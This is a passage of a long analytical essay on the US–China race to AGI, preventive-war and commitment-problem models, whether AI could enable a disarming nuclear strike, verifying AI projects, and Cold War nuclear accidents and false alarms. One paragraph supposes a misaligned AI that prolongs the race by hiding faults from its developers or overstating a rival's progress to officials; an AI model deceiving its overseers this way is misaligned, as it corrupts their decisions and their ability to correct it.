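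Root is less hopeful about repetition. In his simplest model, the United States and China sabotage each other. He then adds the wonder weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. A country that might soon face a wonder weapon has more reason to interfere with the project that would create it, and if either side can strike preemptively, the other has to fear it, as in Schelling's game. The contrast with the game in rounds suggests that repetition alone doesn't produce restraint. Much depends on what each side gains or loses between rounds.

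Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the last factor, cumulative risk. A danger that seems tolerable in any one year may not be tolerable over many. If unrestrained competition carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over twenty years would be about 33 percent. In Root's account, the two governments would cooperate mainly on non-proliferation, as the superpowers did, rather than on stopping the race.

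### Promises that a stronger rival could break

In a preventive war, the attacker fears its rival's future strength rather than an imminent attack. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight. War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to it. They may fail to reach one because each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. They may also fail because of a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good settlement but one couldn't be trusted to keep it.

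Suppose countries X and Y divide benefits worth 100 a year for the next twelve years, and the winner of a war would take them all. X has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 a year by fighting, so X can expect 60 a year from war. Next year a new technology will reverse the odds. Y could then expect 60 a year from fighting and would accept no less in a peaceful split, leaving X at most 40.

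Even if Y gave X everything this year, X would receive only 540 in total from peace (100 + 11 × 40), while it can expect 720 from attacking now. Yet both would be better off if Y let X have 65 a year throughout. X would receive 780, and Y would receive 420 instead of the 240 it could expect from war. X attacks because nothing would make Y keep a promise to do this once Y was stronger, even if Y is sincere today.

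AGI could create the same problem. A government on the verge of building it might promise to share the benefits and never use it to dominate anyone, but the power its rivals feared would also let it break the promise. Safety research wouldn't solve this, because a perfectly obedient AGI would give its owner the same power.

With these numbers, peace fails only if the odds shift by about 24 percentage points or more within the year. If the same reversal took eight years, at five points a year, Y could always offer X enough to make waiting worthwhile. The dispute between Mazarr and MAIM's supporters over how suddenly superintelligence will arrive therefore bears directly on how likely preventive war is.

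The losses from fighting matter as well. If war made each side lose 40 a year, attacking today would be worth only 30 a year to X, which could do better by accepting a weaker position. Between nuclear powers the losses would be enormous, so preventive war would make sense only if AGI offered an overwhelming advantage. Sabotage risks much smaller losses, and a government unwilling to start a war might still try it. But it might also gain less. If the sabotage only delayed the rival for a year or two, the attacker would soon face the same choice again, with an angrier opponent.

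RAND's AGI researchers mostly regard preventive attack as a danger to reduce. Mazarr, writing for a RAND project on threats to stability during the race, proposed mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. He suggests that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. This addresses the fear of sabotage, but not the fear of what a successful project would allow its owner to do. His strategy also includes resilience, which is more relevant to the second fear because a country that could withstand its rival's new weapons would have less to lose by waiting.

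### Companies, misjudgment and the AI itself

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their countries develop AI. In the United States, private companies make most of these decisions, and a company bears only part of the harm an accident would do. If c is 20 but a company treats only half of it as its own loss, then c is 10 for that company. In the example above, it would accelerate whatever its competitors did, even though its government would prefer to coordinate. There are also several leading companies, and Armstrong and his colleagues found that additional competitors can increase the danger. A government that wanted to slow down would therefore have to restrain its own companies before it could promise anything to a rival.

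The RAND model also assumes that both countries see the risk the same way. Suppose one government puts the shared cost at 10 and the other at 20. The less worried government will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried one would hold back if the other did, but since the other will race, it does better to race too. By their own estimates they end up with 50 and 40, when each could have had 60 if both had held back. Persuading one government of the danger is not enough to prevent a race, which is why Chinese doubts about runaway AI at the 2024 talks mattered.

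Private information makes this harder. A laboratory may exaggerate its progress to impress investors or hide it to avoid alarming a rival, and a government may overstate a rival's progress to win funding from its legislature. To simplify his first game, Schelling assumed that both sides knew each other's chance of attacking irrationally. Nobody has a comparable figure for a foreign AI programme, so two governments might each believe that the other is on the wrong side of the threshold.

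All of these models treat AGI as a prize that carries some risk, not as a participant. In the RAND model, c is a fixed number that depends only on how fast the countries work. But a misaligned system might want the race to continue. It could hide a fault that would have led its developers to stop, or, if officials relied on it to analyse intelligence, overstate how close the rival was to catching up. The danger of racing would then depend partly on the system's own choices.

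## Can an AI lead defeat nuclear retaliation, and would rivals see it coming?

In Schelling's game and RAND's model of the race to AGI, a government's best choice depends on how much it would gain by going first and on what it believes about its rival. Analysts disagree about both for AGI. Some expect AGI to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. But the United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, and nobody can safely dominate a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities. To give its owner that advantage, AGI would have to remove this ability before the other side noticed and responded.

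### What a disarming attack would have to achieve

Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a splendid first strike. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described the obstacles in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit. An attacker would have to hit every silo, mobile launcher and submarine at almost the same moment. Otherwise it would have to stop any surviving forces from launching, or shoot down what they launched.

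Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. It could also search satellite images for mobile launchers, large trucks that crews hide under bridges and netting and move in short bursts.

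Missile-defence interceptors have less than half an hour to stop a long-range missile, and an enemy can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned that an American system could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Even an attack that killed an enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone.

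An example with invented numbers shows how hard this is. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers with one missile each. An attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. If these chances are independent, it destroys everything only about 28 percent of the time. If the attacker also has a missile defence that stops nine missiles in ten, and each submarine carries 12 missiles, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 75 percent. A combination of imperfect measures is therefore much more dangerous than any of them alone, but the attacker would still face a one in four chance of nuclear retaliation. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one unforeseen decoy could spoil many of the attacker's shots at once.

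Strategists also disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter. In the classic theory, an attacker that destroyed 90 percent of the Russian arsenal would gain nothing useful, since the other 10 percent would devastate the attacker. American policy has long followed another view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so the ability to limit damage is worth having. On that view, AI could matter well before it made possible an attack that prevented all retaliation.

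### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. He thinks the bomb was revolutionary because a country could use it on an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares a war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match decided by size and strength. Between nuclear powers, war is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. A poorer country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer one, so even the huge economic growth that AGI might bring would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival.

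Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or get the information needed to predict a general's coin toss. Nor could it reliably estimate the odds of a splendid first strike, because success would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. The defender would also have many possible responses. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country or release underwater drones near its ports. If submarines became detectable in the open ocean, Russia could move its own to Lake Baikal, where enemy ships could not follow.

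The argument covers a nuclear state's survival, not its other interests. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that nuclear deterrence would fail against a system that could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful. He expects AGI to do more harm by helping individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals.

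### The case that a lead could be enough

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks that disarming attacks have been too expensive, but that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s. He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. A defender can't keep up if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but could easily do so if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. A country with a large AI lead could then afford radar satellites to search for submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rivals still paid the old prices for their weapons.

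Pimpale's evidence on costs supports a smaller change than this. He cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where production accounted for 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI reduced every other expense to nothing, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and a $10 million interceptor would still cost more than the missile it was meant to stop. Pimpale expects further savings in production, partly because research and testing are all that make some components expensive. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But a hundredfold fall would require AI to transform manufacturing as well as design.

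The disagreement with Fearon is largely about how cheaply and quickly the weaker country could respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that many countermeasures are simple, such as covering roads with netting or driving launchers faster. But if AI improved faster than a government could adapt its forces, those forces would be vulnerable at times. Soviet submarines were similarly vulnerable during parts of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. They were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a splendid first strike. Even a country with a real advantage might not use it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with the bomb.

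### AI as a means of deception

AI could also make nuclear forces harder to find. RAND's Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), rejects the idea that enough sensors and computing power would let a commander see the whole battlefield. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), Lin's review of the book, explains two of Geist's reasons. Some of the data will be faulty or planted by the enemy, and deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. And as sensors multiply, the computing needed to combine their reports into one consistent picture can grow faster than anyone can add computers. That computation could take years, which is too long for an attacker trying to destroy launchers that move every few hours.

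Lin cautions that the results from computer science concern the worst cases and that real battlefields may be easier. Lin adds that an approximate answer, which often needs far less computing, may be good enough. So the mathematics doesn't prove that finding mobile missiles is impossible, and Geist's case depends at least as much on what the hider does.

The hider has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its countermeasures against them, while the attacker has to guess at both. Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the hider, in what he calls fog-of-war machines. Karadeniz's (2025) review of his book describes these as deception systems that combine techniques such as deepfakes, false signals and fake radar images. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's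 worry that superintelligence might make a disarming strike possible.

Deception would help protect retaliatory forces, but it could make a crisis more confusing. A technique that hides a launcher from satellites could perhaps also create false signs of an attack. Geist thinks AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if those forces stay safe.

### When only the belief exists

A belief among governments that AI could disarm a nuclear power could be dangerous even if it were false. If Chinese leaders wrongly concluded that American AI could find nearly all their missiles, they would expect Washington to fear retaliation less and therefore, in terms of Schelling's game, to have a lower threshold for attacking in a crisis. China might respond by building more warheads, preparing to launch on warning, or letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. These steps would make its deterrent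 harder to defeat, but they would also make an accident or a false alarm more dangerous. Pimpale expects governments to react in such ways before anyone has built the systems they fear.

Russia has already reacted to US missile defences that were mostly a future threat. After the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, its defences still could not stop a full Russian attack. But according to Fearon, worry about them seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances on its own.

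False beliefs could also lead a government to trust its own AI too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links the risks that countries will take in using AI in nuclear systems to how beliefs about AI progress compare with actual progress. A government that overestimated the technology might rely on it to interpret warnings of an attack.

Karl Mueller's essay in the Perry World House and RAND collection focuses on beliefs, but he does not think they will inevitably lead to war. Leaders seldom go to war knowing the risk is large, and they have been deterred far more often than not. China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He recognises that AI companies, which attract investment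 by making large claims, have more influence over this than the US government does.

### What the superpowers could see

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a Corona spy satellite for the first time, and by September 1961 its intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers. Satellites worked well for this because missile sites and shipyards were large and took years to build. Missiles also had to be flight-tested before anyone could rely on them, and radars could track the tests. Seismographs could record underground nuclear explosions.

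Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. So under the SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, if a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Negotiators on AI might use a similar rule and treat every data centre above a certain size as capable of the most dangerous work, whatever its owner said it was used for.

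Outsiders were much worse at detecting biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them, then expanded a secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, which appeared to be civilian. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. The same laboratories and equipment could serve medicine or war, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because of this kind of difficulty.

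Governments can sometimes make military and civilian uses easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe note that American and Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same kind of launch sites in the 1960s. By the 1970s the military had put its missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. This made inspection easier, although neither side had done it for that reason. AI developers have less reason to separate military from civilian systems, since the military can adapt a commercial model cheaply.

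### What rivals can see of an AI project

| | Nuclear forces | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from above | Silos, bomber bases, submarines in port | Large data centres, their power supply and cooling |
| Supplies that outsiders can track | Uranium and the plants that enrich it | Advanced chips, until smugglers or shell companies get them |
| Evidence that it works | Missile flights and nuclear tests | Published models and test scores, if the developer releases them |
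| Usually hidden | Warheads inside a missile, submarines at sea | Algorithms, training data, unreleased models, what the chips are doing |
| Time a large change takes | Years | Perhaps months, and less for a new algorithm |

Jason Ross Arnold argues in an AI Frontiers article on MAIM's observability problem that spies and satellites would mostly watch the wrong things. A government can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built far more cheaply than leading American ones, partly through better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

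Arnold also doubts that intelligence agencies could keep up. A breakthrough might come faster than they could confirm it, and they would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories with many sites. American laboratories' poor security makes them easier to watch than Chinese ones. Spying could increase tension, because an agent who checks a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

These gaps could cause opposite mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or they might miss an important new model design and fail to act. A government that thinks failing to act would be fatal will accept a higher risk of mistaken sabotage.

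Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they did to MAIM's other critics, that the danger comes from the race itself. They propose talks, inspections and checks on where advanced chips are. But MAIM calls for governments to act on what they see, so bad information would do it more harm than it would do a policy of protecting one's own systems. The race has also already begun, and some of the inspection tools are still at an early stage.

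Chips do give inspectors one advantage, because each can do only so many calculations per second. If a developer could account for nearly all its chips' work, as Miles Brundage suggests, little capacity would be left for a secret project. This accounting would not reveal a better algorithm, which might achieve more with the same chips. To confirm that a company had used its chips for commercial work, inspectors would also have to distinguish that work from research, which might require access that the company and its government would refuse.

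How much rivals could see would also depend on how a country used AI against their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy noted that others would notice if it filled the oceans with sensors or built an enormous missile defence. But if AI made much better use of intelligence that the country already collected, nothing visible would change. Rivals would therefore have more time to respond to sensors or missile defences, which are also the slower and more expensive route to nuclear dominance.

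### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps favours a faster, more open race because, before AGI arrives, governments expect a major change but can't tell how close a rival is or how that rival would respond to pressure. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She adds that once AGI arrived, it could help by forecasting the effects of a blockade or sanctions, or by warning leaders how a rival would interpret a military exercise. Governments and companies could build separate simulations with shared rules for testing them, so that rivals would at least start from similar estimates of what might happen. She thinks test results, computing use and some disclosure of new models would be enough, and does not require anyone to publish a model's inner workings.

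One reason to hesitate is Brundage's answer that speed itself leads developers to cut corners on safety. Another is that competition may reduce the openness on which Kreps relies. She acknowledges that a state could lose by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. But she offers only gradual steps towards openness, and a faster race would not leave time for them.

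Her historical example is also less helpful than it looks. The Cuban crisis came more than a year after Corona had shown American officials that the Soviet Union was far behind. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described the strength of American forces, so Soviet leaders knew that American officials were aware of the gap. Better information had removed an American fear but made Soviet weakness more obvious. Relations became steadier after both sides had protected their weapons. Seeing a rival's AI lead clearly could likewise frighten a country that could not counter it.

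Fearon and Mueller also give reasons to doubt the forecasts. Crises between great powers are rare, and each depends on many choices that nobody can observe, so an AI system could learn very little about them from past data. Leaders would also struggle to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. Two governments with similar simulations might still make different assumptions about each other's intentions, which are usually what they disagree about.

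### How long a lead might last

The contributors to the collection disagree about when AGI will arrive. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and Vaynman and Volpe think it could emerge in five to ten. Mueller does not expect it before the 2030s, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Shortening the ambiguous period is therefore a very different proposal if that period would last thirty years than if it would last two.

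Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in 2026 that public models trail the best by a few months at most, which suggests that the leaders are still close together. Weapons take much longer than that to build. The first satellite in the American radar constellation that Pimpale describes is due to launch in 2028, and a large missile defence would take many years. A lead of a few months would have to grow considerably before it threatened another country's nuclear forces.

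An AI lead might defeat nuclear retaliation if AI began to improve itself recursively, and estimates based on published models are a poor guide to what laboratories have not released. AI's abilities are also uneven. In June 2026 Pimpale described AI as fairly mature at writing software but much less developed in other kinds of engineering, though he thought its abilities in different fields were improving at about the same rate. Cyberattacks are the most likely exception to an otherwise slow timetable, because they need no new factories. Pimpale doubts that anyone could simply hack an early-warning system, but he thinks Mythos showed that AI might find enough flaws to delay or confuse one. Such an attack would still be hard to rely on, because testing it on the real network would risk discovery.

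### What evidence would settle the disputes

A navy could test Fearon's confidence on its own submarines. It could give one team the best available AI and only the data an enemy might collect, while the crews used any decoys and tactics they liked. If the team could follow most of the boats for months, it would be wrong to treat them as safe. The results would be secret, but outsiders might notice if navies began keeping submarines closer to home or building many more of them. Outsiders could also compare the prices of new interceptors with those of missiles and decoys. If AI-assisted companies made interceptors cheaper than the missiles they are meant to stop, that would support Pimpale's prediction.

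Governments could more easily test whether they would see a rival's AI lead coming. Before each important release by a foreign company, intelligence agencies could record what they expected the model to do and how confident they were, then compare this with its performance. Repeated surprises like DeepSeek's would count heavily against any policy that needed quick and accurate warning. Governments could also hold trial inspections in which a data centre's owner tried to hide automated AI research among ordinary commercial work. If inspectors usually found it without seeing the company's code, Hendrycks and Khoja's hopes for verification would seem much more realistic.

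To assess Kreps's argument, it would help to know whether companies and governments publish more or less about their most capable models as competition increases. If they publish less, a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty but make each month of it harder to interpret.

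## Can organisations keep dangerous technology safe? The nuclear record

A government that protects its nuclear weapons so that it can always retaliate must also keep them from going off by mistake. Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, two American political scientists, argued for about twenty years over how reliably governments can do this. Waltz thought that fear of destruction would make any owner careful. Sagan answered that large organisations look after the weapons and make mistakes that their leaders neither want nor hear about.

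### Fear and routine

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) observed that states are careless about war when they expect to lose little. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1854 and blundered into the Crimean War with little information. Kennedy and Khrushchev, who might have lost everything, were very cautious in 1962. Leaders don't have to be wise to be cautious, as long as they notice what they could lose in a war. Waltz gave the example of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, who slaughtered his own people but stopped provoking Britain once it seemed that British troops might come.

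Waltz applied the same reasoning to accidents. A deterrent force must survive an attack, not fire on false alarms, and never go off without authority. He argued that a new nuclear state would have "every incentive" to take good care of its weapons, since a single stray warhead could bring retaliation. He added that the existing nuclear powers had kept control of their weapons even when the weapons were crude and relations between those powers were at their worst. He found it odd that a good nuclear record made people pessimistic about the future, and he concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make peace more secure.

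Sagan and Waltz later debated the question in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, where Sagan (2003) objected that Waltz had confused what rational states should do with what real states will do. People in a large organisation can attend to only a few things at once, so they follow routines, look for trouble where they found it before, and accept the first tolerable solution. Units within the organisation also compete for money, independence and promotion.

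The US Navy's leaders were reluctant to sponsor the Polaris missile submarines that later helped to steady the Cold War, because they feared losing money for their traditional programmes. Officers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) resisted RAND's study of bomber bases, and the analysts succeeded only by appealing to more senior Air Force leaders. In June 1967 the Egyptian air force ended its dawn patrols at 7:30 every day. Israel noticed this and attacked at 7:45, while the pilots were at breakfast.

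Sagan expected new nuclear states to run greater risks than the superpowers had. Many would have little money for safety devices and would keep their programmes too secret for anyone to criticise. Rivals with a common border would have only minutes to judge a warning. A leader who feared being killed suddenly might also let officers fire on their own judgment. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein told commanders to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. That January, American aircraft bombed an ammunition store near Basra. The explosion was so large that Soviet and Israeli officials asked whether the United States had used a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi officers could have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

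Waltz suspected that some people worried about poorer countries having nuclear weapons because of old imperial prejudice. The charge doesn't fit Sagan well, because most of his evidence comes from the United States. Both men agreed that small nuclear forces are easier to control. Sagan wanted Russia and America to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with very small arsenals, warheads under civilian control, and weapon components stored away from the missiles and aircraft.

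### Two theories of accidents

Behind this debate was a dispute among researchers who study hazardous industries. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however good their operators are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that events follow quickly in a fixed order, with little time for anyone to stop and think.

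Perrow's best-known example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed on their pipes after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The instruments misled the operators into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, but together they left the operators unable to understand what was happening while the core kept heating.

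Perrow thought that the danger came from combining complexity with tight coupling. A university is complex, but most of its problems can wait, while an assembly line is tightly coupled, but anyone can see where it has jammed. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

High-reliability theorists, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few disasters, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. They recognised that people are not perfectly rational. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan describes their belief that well-designed and well-managed organisations can make up for human failings. The theorists identified four main conditions for this, and normal accident theorists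 doubt each of them.

| Condition | Why it should prevent accidents | Why normal accident theorists doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders put safety first | They pay for training and spare equipment | Leaders also want output and readiness, and cannot control every unit |
| Redundancy, or backup devices and people | If one fails, another does its job | Backups add complexity and can fail together |
| Decentralised authority and a strong shared culture | People close to a problem can act at once, and will act alike | Tight coupling calls for central control, and a strong culture can encourage cover-ups |
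| Learning by trial and error | People find mistakes and correct them | Operators hide mistakes, and leaders blame operators instead of changing the system |

The deepest disagreement is over authority. Perrow thought that a complex system needs people on the spot who can improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs obedience to a central plan, so no organisation can meet the demands of a system that is both. High-reliability theorists reply that years of training can teach people to make the choice their superiors would have made. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees an obstacle on the deck can stop a landing.

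American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory, because they had ample money, strict discipline and leaders who dreaded an accident. If high-reliability theorists were right, there should have been few dangerous incidents, and the armed forces should have corrected their causes. Perrow's theory implied that incidents would keep arising from unforeseen combinations of events, especially during a crisis, when more weapons were ready and people had less time.

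### October 1962

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly secret records to look for such incidents and found several in the Cuban missile crisis. Before the crisis, SAC had ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It put nuclear warheads on nine of them, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Nobody in charge had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for the start of an attack. No American safeguard stopped the test, which did no harm because the Soviet Union didn't react.

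At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their new Minuteman missiles so they could launch them without outside authority. This seriously breached the safety rules, and the main protection left was that none of the officers tried to launch a missile. After the crisis, people at the base altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what had happened.

On 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

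Three days later the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) was warned that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a tape that simulated an attack just as a real satellite came into view. Controllers realised this only after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion.

According to Sagan, the armed forces did not change the relevant procedures after the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Tampa incidents, and commanders repeated many of the same risky operations during the alert of October 1973. This is strong evidence against the idea that organisations learn from their mistakes, since senior officers can't correct faults that their subordinates hide from them.

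### Safety devices that create new dangers

In the late 1950s the United States began building radars at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles, and SAC planned to launch its bombers if the radars signalled an attack. If the link to the radars went dead, nobody would know whether a cable had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base. NORAD therefore installed sensors at Thule that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted its own way to check, so it also kept a B-52 bomber circling above the base.

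This extra safeguard soon proved useful. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of nuclear mishaps, SAC lost contact with NORAD and all the warning radars at the same time on 24 November 1961. Its bomber crews prepared for take-off until a B-52 near Thule reported that the base was intact. SAC had thought its communication lines were independent, but they all passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

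The bombers over Thule belonged to SAC's airborne alert force, so they carried hydrogen bombs. In January 1968 one of them caught fire, apparently because seat cushions were blocking a hot-air vent, according to PS Audio's *Command and Control*. The crew bailed out and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs exploded, scattering radioactive material, but the bombs' design prevented a nuclear explosion. Wentworth, citing the recollections of a friend who worked there, adds that the aircraft narrowly missed the building that housed the sensors' cable.

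If a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, the sensors might have reported it, and the radar and the bomber would have gone silent. SAC would have taken these signs as proof of a Soviet attack. Sagan found that nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC's headquarters had imagined such an accident. The United States stopped its airborne alert flights the day after the accident, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, but SAC kept planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

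Backups can add less safety than they appear to. If two alarms each fail independently one time in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if both depend on the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000, both are out of action about 11 times in 10,000, and adding a third alarm to that supply hardly helps. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Working backups can hide the shared weakness from operators until it causes a failure.

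Organisations can also add safeguards for reasons that have little to do with safety. After an accident they need to be seen to act, and a unit that runs its own device gains money and independence. Still, the Thule flights show that redundancy can help. The B-52 resolved a dangerous false alarm in 1961, and SAC could have sent an unarmed aircraft to do the same job. The danger came from using armed bombers on alert to monitor the base, and someone assigned to look for flaws might have noticed this.

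### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes to resolve the alarm. Satellites and radars, which could detect missiles independently of NORAD's computers, showed no attack. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

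Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack had moved from a computer test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. New procedures kept training tapes off the main system.

These procedures could not prevent the failures of the following June. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages to SAC and the Pentagon to confirm that the lines were working. The messages looked like attack warnings but gave the number of missiles as zero. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros changed to twos, and SAC received reports of 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD then ran its computers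 for three days to find the fault. It recurred on 6 June, and the crews returned to their aircraft.

Investigators blamed a failed 46-cent chip. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and warned that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert. He said the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. NORAD had learned something since November, because it launched no fighters this time. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, for reasons the National Security Archive calls mysterious.

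Sagan thought officials were too ready to blame a chip or an operator when the trouble lay in the design of the warning system. Designers had given routine check messages the same form as attack warnings, so a minor fault in one could put bombers on alert. He also argued that officers might have reacted more strongly during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. His account needs some caution because he wrote before the government released many of the documents. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses them to reconstruct the events and notes that accounts still differ on some points.

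Journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American alert and raised their own. An unnamed American defence official replied that he hoped their safeguards were as good as the American ones. The American checks worked on both occasions, but they could not affect how Soviet officers would interpret the alert.

### What a clean record proves

Optimists reply that none of these incidents led to a nuclear war. Waltz thought that leaders and officers were careful because they had every reason to be. A high-reliability theorist could add that redundancy worked during the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, since independent sensors contradicted the computers and trained people trusted the sensor data.

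The Soviet test of 1949 gave the world a second nuclear power, and the 77 years since have passed without a nuclear war between nuclear powers. If the risk of such a war were the same every year, say p, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be (1 − p)^77, which falls to 5 percent when p is a little under 4 percent. At 95 percent confidence, therefore, the record cannot rule out a yearly risk up to that level.

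| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 2% | 21% | 64% |
| 3.9% | 5% | 86% |

The record does give Waltz some support. Suppose someone in 1949 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent. After 77 years without nuclear war, that person should favour the lower figure by two to one. But this still leaves a one in three chance that the yearly risk is 1 percent, and at that rate nuclear war is more likely than not within 70 years. A normal accident theorist could accept either figure, because the theory predicts that a disaster will happen eventually but not when.

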